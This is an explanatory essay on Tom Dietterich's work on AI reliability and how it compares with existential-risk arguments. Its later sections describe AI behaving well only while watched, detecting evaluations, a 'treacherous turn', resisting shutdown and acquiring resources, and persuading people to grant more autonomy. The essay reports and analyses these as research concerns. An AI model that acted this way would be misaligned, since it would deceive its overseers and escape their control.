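Dietterich calls this the false alarm rate, a term that more often means the share of innocent people whom a system wrongly flags. That share must have been much lower. For example, if the cameras had scanned 500,000 innocent people, 2,451 false alarms would amount to about 0.5 percent. Most alarms can still be false because the targets are rare, as novel objects on a road are. The police also set a low threshold to avoid missing anyone.

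The 2,685 alarms come to about 179 per event. Dietterich thought a careful police force could handle them by having people check every alarm, looking for patterns in the errors and keeping the list of warrants up to date. But he could not imagine an organization that would make the same technology safe on an officer's body camera. An officer confronting a possibly armed person has no time to check an alarm, even though about nine in ten may be wrong.

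Police in Edmonton, Canada, have since tested body cameras with facial recognition. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) announced that up to 50 officers would wear the cameras from December 3, 2025, in the first police test of a system from Axon. The Western Standard reported that the software ran in "Silent Mode", so officers received no alerts on duty, and trained staff reviewed possible matches later. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that a fault stopped the matching for a week. Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that the police had no approval for the trial, and the police replied that they only needed to submit a privacy assessment. They were expected to publish a report before going further.

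The trial therefore avoided the situation that worried Dietterich. But one stated aim of the cameras is to make officers safer, and a match that arrives after the shift comes too late to be a warning. If the police switch on live alerts, his objection will fully apply.

### When may a machine halt its operators?

Dietterich's third lesson is that AI should monitor the people it works with. He expected better technology to detect overconfidence, complacency, reduced attention and hubris in a team. In the AIhub version, he argued that if any member of a high-reliability organization can halt operations after spotting a problem, the AI should be able to as well.

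In *AI Profiles*, Neumann (2019) asked Dietterich whether the human or the AI should be in charge. Dietterich doubted that this was the right question, because every member shares responsibility for the team's performance, but he said that the human leader should bear the ultimate moral responsibility. His third lesson is in some tension with that answer, because the AI could overrule the leader for being headstrong. The AI will sometimes stop a commander who is right to persist, since such a commander can look much like one who is wrong.

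On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that this works because aborting puts the aircraft in a safe state, usually in fairly empty sky. At busy airports, some pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. By the same reasoning, an AI monitor could usually halt a warehouse robot safely, but stopping a surgical robot halfway through an operation might kill the patient. In his slides, Dietterich calls for the AI to switch to a "safe backup plan", which works only if designers have found one in advance. Someone outside the team would also need to review the AI's halts and the cases where it should have ordered one but did not.

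### How good is the evidence from high-reliability organizations?

Researchers chose the original high-reliability organizations (HROs) for their good safety records and then looked for practices the organizations shared. Leveson and colleagues object that this method cannot show that the practices caused the good records. Researchers would also need to know how often organizations with bad records follow the same practices.

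The political scientist Scott Sagan had earlier tested the theory on US nuclear weapons, using formerly classified archives. *The limits of safety* (1993) describes a series of close calls and concludes that backup systems, discipline and learning by trial and error had not made the arsenal safe. But Leveson and colleagues note that close calls can be read as evidence of either luck or a well-defended system, and that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. They are equally critical of Perrow, whose theory puts aircraft among the most accident-prone technologies even though commercial flying is very safe.

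The HROs also had advantages that few users of AI share. Their staff knew almost everything technical about their work, and the technology changed slowly. Air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years. Researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. Dietterich, by contrast, assumes that no model is complete, and AI systems can change within months. The organizations that most need to become highly reliable may therefore be the least able to adopt the carriers' practices.

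Reliability also does not guarantee safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. Leveson and colleagues use the Mars Polar Lander to show the difference. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during its descent, they produced a brief, expected signal. The software treated this signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though no component had failed. An organization that focuses on preventing component failures can miss accidents of this kind.

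HRO research also tends to begin when an organization receives its equipment, a limitation that *Machine Failing* criticizes. By then, the developers have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. In 1991, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because of a software timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the system for so long without restarting it. *Machine Failing* concludes that a better culture in the Army could not have prevented the failure. A better culture that included the contractor might have, because an HRO shares reports of anomalies widely in the hope that the right person will see them. The study also traces the Vincennes disaster to decisions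 made long before the ship went to sea.

These objections weaken the first lesson most, because it holds only if copying the five attributes produces the same safety record. The second lesson depends much less on HRO theory, since an officer in a firefight has no time to check a doubtful alarm even if the theory is wrong about why aircraft carriers are safe.

### Safety as control

Dietterich later adopted much of Leveson's alternative, which treats safety as a control problem. An organization has to keep a system within safe limits despite disturbances, much as a thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature despite changes in the weather. Every controller, human or automatic, needs a model of the thing it controls, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong. The Mars lander's software, for example, registered the spacecraft as being on the ground while it was still in the air.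 This extends Dietterich's original worry about wrong models beyond machines to managers and regulators.

In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) counts government regulators, elected officials and the organizations that build and operate a system as parts of its controller. The disturbances include new hazards, as well as budget cuts and staff reductions, which can gradually push a system toward the edge of safety. The abstract of his May 2026 lecture at Princeton adds staff turnover and new regulations to the list. Until now, people have made the necessary corrections. Dietterich asks whether AI could help them by detecting novelties and near misses, diagnosing problems and suggesting repairs.

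Dietterich proposes counting anomalies and near misses because they can reveal a new kind of failure before it harms anyone. If a company's count of near misses falls from 40 a month to 10, its system may have become safer, but a high-reliability organization (HRO) would first suspect that its detectors had become worse.

Some near misses are easy to detect. Engineers set a safety margin around each known hazard, and sensors detect when the system enters it, such as when a car brakes very hard. Other near misses are counterfactual. Suppose a self-driving car must stay at least 2 meters from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, the car passes far enough away and records no problem, even though it would have broken the rule if the pedestrian hadn't moved.

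Dietterich's earlier slides define such events formally. Let $U(s)$ measure how good a state $s$ is. Take the state $s_t$ that actually occurred, slightly change an earlier state or action, and work out the state $s'_t$ that would have followed. The event was a near miss if

$$U(s'_t)\ll U(s_t),$$

which means that the alternative would have been much worse. If a safe pass scores 0 and a collision scores −100, replacing the jump with another step forward lowers the score from 0 to −100. The calculation requires a causal model of how the pedestrian and the car affect each other, and Dietterich still listed methods for this as a research need in 2025. It also requires a limit on the imagined change. Almost any moment on a two-lane road becomes a near miss if the oncoming driver might have swerved, so engineers would need something like the perturbation budget from the 2016 address.

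Dietterich's last proposal is continual redesign. Minimizing cost, weight and power pushes a design toward the boundary that worried him in 2016, where it withstands known hazards but is fragile against new ones. He borrows the safety researcher David Woods's idea that a resilient system is "poised to adapt". He says developers should treat the original design as one path through a space of possible designs, and keep their tools and process ready to take another when conditions change. But each redesign may bring new faults, and continual redesign gives up the technical stability that helped make the original HROs safe.

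### The school in Minab

A recent disaster shows how an organization can lose information it already has. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that puts the number of children killed at 123 or more. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media gave a figure of 168 children and 14 adults.

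Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI led to the attack on an Iranian primary school. Citing US reports, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) adds in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) that American intelligence had listed the site as military years earlier, but images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, expected Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, to flag outdated information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude model. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying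 data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

Earlier accounts blamed people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on unnamed sources, and officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because over-reliance on software is also a human mistake. Leveson and colleagues had described the pattern in 2009, in which two decision-makers can each believe that the other is taking the necessary action. A high-reliability organization would have circulated the analyst's note instead of leaving it in a separate system.

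Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, Egypt Independent reports, but the Pentagon had still not released its review as of September 20, according to Erfan. Without it, any judgment of how much each cause contributed relies on what unnamed officials have told reporters, and the official findings could change that judgment.

Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Dietterich has proposed using AI to catch this sort of error, but the new checks could fail as the old ones did if staff again assume the software checks something it doesn't.

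## How does this agenda differ from work on existential risk?

Dietterich works on making AI systems reliable. Researchers on existential risk worry about disasters that, unlike a plane crash or a mistaken missile strike, would leave society no chance to change its procedures and try again. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, define AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks that matter morally at least as much as human extinction. Slides from the STAI Summer School (2023) distinguish this work from efforts to make current systems reliable, and give the self-driving car as the classic example of those efforts. People who worry about extinction have still interviewed Dietterich, argued with him and funded some of his research.

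### Dietterich's views in 2014 and 2015

In *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), the charity evaluator GiveWell records that Dietterich saw no evidence that a runaway chain reaction of AI self-improvement was likely, although he did not rule it out. He saw memory as one obstacle, because CALO, a learning assistant funded by the US military, filled its disk drives after about a week, and few researchers were studying how a machine could forget. He also saw much less economic incentive to automate tasks that people already do well. That argument has not held up, because companies now leave much of their programming to AI even though people already did it well.

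In January 2015, Dietterich and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a former AAAI president, published the blog post *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. A user on LessWrong, a forum where many members discuss extinction from AI, accused them of playing down the danger, quoting them as placing AI doomsday scenarios "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". Others replied that the excerpt stopped mid-paragraph and misrepresented the article. One pointed out that Dietterich and Horvitz were the second and third names on an open letter about AI safety from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The accuser offered to change the thread's title, which now reads *(misleading title removed)*.

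The version that Dietterich and Horvitz published later that year, *Rise of Concerns About AI* in *Communications of the ACM*, mostly supports their defenders. It omits the line about science fiction and calls on computer scientists to keep studying loss of control, even if they think the risk is very small and far off. It also puts nearer problems first: bugs, cyberattacks, machines that follow orders too literally, confused handovers between people and machines, and economic disruption. But the LessWrong user had also complained that Dietterich and Horvitz never considered whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be a different kind of control problem, and the published article does not address this.

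Dietterich was blunter in March 2015, when he said that the biggest risk is that the algorithms "may not always work" (Stauth 2015, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*). He considered self-aware machines that try to exterminate people closer to science fiction. But he welcomed Elon Musk's $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute for safety research.

The institute's grant program, which Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project funded, then awarded Dietterich $200,000 for work on unknown unknowns. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (2016), the proposal was for systems that first rule out unsafe outcomes and only then maximize their score. The grant supported the research that led to a guaranteed detection rate for novel objects. The team also tested conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels that should contain the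 right one at a chosen rate. It worked well on familiar classes. But when the team tested a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on objects from new classes, more training data made the forest more confident in its wrong answers.

### Four steps to an intelligence explosion

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could build a more capable successor. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), an essay for the website Edge, Dietterich argued that this could not happen by accident. Somebody would have to build a system that repeats four steps:

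1. It experiments on the world, because pure reasoning extends knowledge only in special cases such as mathematics.
2. It discovers simplifying structure, meaning regularities that make hard problems cheaper to solve.
3. It uses these discoveries to design new computing devices and algorithms.
4. It grants the new systems autonomy and resources, so that they can repeat the process.

Dietterich thought machines could already experiment and design algorithms, but he knew of none that had taken the fourth step. He thought the first three steps were harmless without the fourth and could be very beneficial. For example, if an automated laboratory designs a better chip, the chip is only a design until somebody builds it and lets it run its own experiments.

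Dietterich considered ways to stop the process before its fourth step. The second step might fail if no useful structure remained to be found, but few computer scientists would say their field had reached its limits. Governments could regulate the third step, but this would be hard to enforce. He therefore proposed control at the fourth step, where people can limit the resources a new system receives. Some critics had warned that a devious system could persuade people to give it more. Dietterich replied that this made great science fiction and that engineers limit the resources of untested devices every day.

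### Does computational complexity stand in the way?

Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in 2015 that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits on algorithms, though they allowed that self-design might bring significant jumps in ability. The Edge essay explains the reasoning. Most interesting problems, including planning under many constraints and finding the best strategy in a game, are NP-hard. Computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem efficiently. If each extra variable doubles the work, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about 10 more variables, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Extra speed would therefore help little unless the machines kept discovering new structure to exploit.

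This belief about NP-hard problems depends on the unproven conjecture that P does not equal NP. Its larger weakness is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and real problems often have structure that the worst ones lack. Satisfiability is NP-hard, yet SATzilla, the solver Dietterich praised in his 2016 address, solved most of its test problems.

A machine also doesn't need perfect answers to overtake people. Finding the best move in Go is NP-hard when the board can be any size, yet *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) notes that Go programs went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing a match to the best. Accepting approximate answers does not remove the worst-case limit, since the Unique Games Conjecture, now proved, implies that for many problems even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard. But human researchers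 face the same limits, so complexity theory offers little evidence about whether AI can overtake them. It gives a better reason to doubt that progress would keep accelerating, because each new shortcut may be harder to find than the last.

### The four steps in late 2026

In 2015 Dietterich wrote that almost nobody used AI to design new algorithms or computing devices. AI companies now use it for part of that work. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the company's merged code. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR called the estimate very uncertain. Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

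Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI speeds up its own progress. In October, it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October statement deserves more weight because it describes measurements. Both could be true if AI help has kept progress going at its old rate while other sources of improvement became harder to find.

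An explosion would require the time AI takes to double in ability to keep shrinking, not just to shrink once. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The next doublings take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and all of them, including the first, fit within 24 months. If every doubling instead takes 6 months, research is twice as fast as before, but there is no explosion. Neither METR's estimate nor DeepMind's statements shows whether the time keeps shrinking.

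Dietterich expected engineers to withhold autonomy and resources from a new system until they understood it. Such a limit can be hard to keep in a market, even when it is easy to set in a laboratory, because customers now pay to give AI systems both. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers at $20 a month. A Dot can send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects. This is still not the fourth step, because people released the agents and decide what they can access.

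The limits are mostly software, such as passwords and permissions. According to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, its most dangerous rating, in one of its models. The fourth step is still a sensible place for control, but Dietterich's claim that it is easy to enforce looks much weaker than it did in 2015.

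### What Dietterich has said since 2023

In 2023 Dietterich and 18 other current, former and incoming presidents of AAAI signed an open letter on managing progress in AI. They raised concerns about errors, bias, threats to privacy, misuse and effects on jobs, and called for research on both short-term and longer-term effects. The letter does not mention extinction or loss of control.

Dietterich concluded in his 2024 lecture slides on language models that "AI is far from being solved." His undated slides for general audiences, *The Many Flavors of Artificial Intelligence & Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a test he ran in 2024. In them he warns of fake people and documents, insecure code, the loss of human skills, and autonomous weapons that criminals could soon obtain. His visions of the future in these slides do not include superintelligence, and he discusses superhuman ability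 only in tools, such as programs that predict how proteins fold.

In an undated interview that mentions GPT-5, a model from 2025, Dietterich said machine learning was in "a moment of crisis". In his example, reported in Oberlin College's *Artificial Intelligence*, a model trained to multiply numbers of up to eight digits fails on 16-digit numbers, although it can state the rules. He inferred that AI may need a fundamentally different design. This makes an early intelligence explosion seem less likely, but the mathematical discoveries of 2026 are evidence against his view.

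### The case for existential risk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* combines two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not value human life. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different goals give a system the same reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth into paperclips. It kills people because they are in its way and might switch it off, not because it hates them.

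Bensinger and colleagues make a similar case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, and that current methods will very likely give it the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's understanding, and they want governments to intervene aggressively. Others give lower odds. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. These figures are personal judgments, and there are no past cases of human extinction to calibrate them against.

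*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, connects these worries to ordinary machine learning. It argues that researchers can study accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, and describes five ways a hypothetical cleaning robot could go wrong. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions didn't mention vases, or cover a mess so that it no longer saw any dirt. It might also behave well only while people checked its work, try something dangerous while learning, or apply habits learned in an office to a factory. The last problem is Dietterich's central concern. He had also proposed tracking as many variables as possible to detect unknown side effects, which might help with the first problem.

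### Where the two agendas part

Dietterich typically worries about systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, while Bostrom and MIRI worry about systems that competently pursue a goal they should never have been given. Several of Dietterich's techniques do not help with the second problem. Suppose a car is ordered to reach the airport as soon as possible, and its objective measures only travel time. A planner that optimizes the worst 10 percent of outcomes would make the slowest trips faster. A novelty detector would not flag ordinary pedestrians on an ordinary street, so the car could run people over even if every part worked as designed.

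Researchers also disagree about whether a catastrophe would come with any warning. High-reliability organizations learn from near misses, and Dietterich wants AI to help find them. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI cooperates because it would lose a conflict, then strikes once it expects to win. In his story, self-driving vehicles crash less often as they become smarter, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. The improvements in reliability are real, but they are not evidence of how a far more capable system would behave. One objection is that some less capable system would probably try too early and fail, producing the near miss that Dietterich hopes for. Bostrom worries that developers would then train away the visible behavior but leave the underlying goal in place. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: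 The System Card* (2026), found more signs than before that the model had detected that it was being evaluated, so a decline in bad behavior during tests may no longer mean that a system is safer.

These disagreements affect what a researcher should work on. In *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch scored research areas by how much they would help prevent existential risks. He gave 1 out of 10 to robustness in new conditions and 8 to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He also expected that robustness would hardly be neglected by 2030. Companies have strong reasons to stop their products from failing, but robustness was still an unsolved problem when the National Academies committee reported in 2025. Someone who gives extinction a very low probability can reasonably rank robustness above interpretability, because robustness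 would save lives now.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, takes a position between the two. Hendrycks had built ImageNet-C with Dietterich, and he also co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on extinction that more than 350 researchers and executives had signed by May 30, 2023 (Goudarzi, 2023). The paper applies ideas from high-reliability organizations and systems safety to existential risk, arguing that a good safety culture and several layers of defense help even when nobody can predict the exact failure. But Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve safety more than it improves general capabilities. The gains in anomaly detection that Dietterich credits to large vision models would count for little by this standard, because the same models also make AI more capable.

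### Where they meet

Dietterich takes the risk of misspecified goals seriously. He included them among the five threats in his 2016 address, and his slides on high-reliability organizations define robustness to include "errors in the problem formulation". In an interview for the Future of Life Institute, given in 2018 or later, he said the big risk is that "we build the wrong system, and so it does the wrong thing." His example was HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he thought was only following its program rather than going rogue. Bostrom could say the same of the paperclip maker. Dietterich considers building the wrong system an old problem of software engineering, but Bostrom thinks superintelligence makes it far worse because people may be unable to correct the program after they start it.

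Some of the technical work overlaps too. In May 2016 Dietterich and his colleague Alan Fern spoke at a MIRI colloquium on explaining uncertainty. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI talk published by the Future of Life Institute, covers problems chosen for highly capable systems. It details one of them, inductive ambiguity identification, in which a system has to detect when its training data support more than one rule. If every bear in the data stands on snow, both "bear" and "snow" fit the examples, but the two rules give different answers for a bear on grass. The system should then ask a person. This is close to Dietterich's novelty detection, except that the uncertain rule might concern what people want.

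The two agendas came closest in February 2025, when Dietterich ended his slides on safety-critical systems by listing reasons general-purpose AI is hard to make safe. It can cause a very wide range of harms, and outside narrow uses it has no operational design domain (a defined set of conditions in which it is meant to work), so the usual engineering process cannot begin. For a truck on a freeway, his slides give an acceptable risk of one death in 100 million hours. Engineers can divide freeway driving into scenarios and test each one, but nobody can list the scenarios for a system that writes software, gives medical advice and answers strangers' email.

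Dietterich also noted that frequent changes in the technology keep changing the system and its potential harms. Finally, he judged the "controller", made up of companies, agencies and rules, to be poorly developed, and he listed competition between countries among its problems. MIRI's call for government action rests on a similar judgment of these institutions. OpenAI may have weakened its own part of the controller in August 2026. Bilge, who writes for the campaign group ControlAI, relays a Financial Times report that the company had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether a model had become too dangerous. The report appeared about a week after OpenAI said it could no longer rule out critical hacking ability.
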